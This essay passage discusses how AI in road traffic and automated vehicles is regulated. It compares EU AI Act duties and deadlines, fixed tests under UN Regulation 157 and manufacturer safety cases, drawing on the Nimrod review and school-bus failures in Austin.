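The European Union's AI Act applies more directly to AI that controls traffic than to AI in cars. It classes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk. A learned speed-limit controller like the one near Nashville would probably fall into this class in Europe, because drivers could get hurt if it failed to warn them of a queue. Its provider would have to manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It is less certain that the class covers software that only suggests moving a few seconds of green light from one road to another.

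*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* correctly states that the EU AI Act treats many driving components as high-risk. This label has little direct effect, because the Act exempts products covered by EU vehicle-approval law from nearly all of its duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. The EU's separate regulation on approving driverless vehicles already combines performance tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

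The duties for high-risk traffic systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which ERTICO says are now in force, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that the Act regulates through other safety laws is 2 August 2028. A city that installs a learned signal controller in the meantime will not have these protections when it does so.

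### Arguments or fixed tests

An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, shows the advantage of a fixed test. In the copy published by Lexploria, a car at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Any laboratory can measure that distance without having to trust the manufacturer. At the same speed, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives 19 or 33 metres, depending on which of the two braking values from the earlier 72 km/h example is used. The regulation sets a single minimum distance, which the proof left dependent on the assumed braking.

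But a rule-maker can only write tests for situations they have thought of. Where Regulation 157 sets no number, it uses the standard of what a competent and careful driver could do. Engineers can also tune a car to a published test, which then becomes one more proxy for safe driving. A standard school-bus test would probably have placed a bus on a straight road and checked whether the car stopped. Many of the cars in Austin did stop, but then drove on because of a prediction about the bus. A safety case that listed the car's goals and how they might conflict would have had a better chance of revealing the fault, if someone had been looking for it.

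People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger. A carmaker with a launch date faces the same temptation to assume its system is safe. Stating in advance which results would refute the safety case, and having someone outside the project look for reasons it could be wrong, should reduce that temptation.

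The outside reviewer may also be weak. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can choose which country's authority to approach, and the other countries generally accept its approval. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs does not require testing organisations to be accredited under the usual laboratory standard, and it lets assessors run confirmatory tests in a simulator, perhaps with the manufacturer's own tools. The road-safety group ETSC objects to using an audit alone to check how a car handles foreign traffic rules. It wants authorities to drive the car in the countries concerned and confirm that it detects when it crosses a border. This seems a modest request, since a few hours of test driving behind a school bus might have revealed many of the failures in Austin.

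It would probably be better to use a short list of fixed tests for undisputed duties and a safety case for everything else. The details of the tests would vary so that engineers can't tune for them. Regulators could also publish the main claims and the results that would refute them without revealing any source code. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

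Software updates will test that framework first. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI in vehicles that would remove the need to approve every updated model again. Manufacturers would save time, and urgent repairs would reach vehicles sooner. But an update introduced the school-bus fault in Austin to cars that had previously waited for buses correctly.
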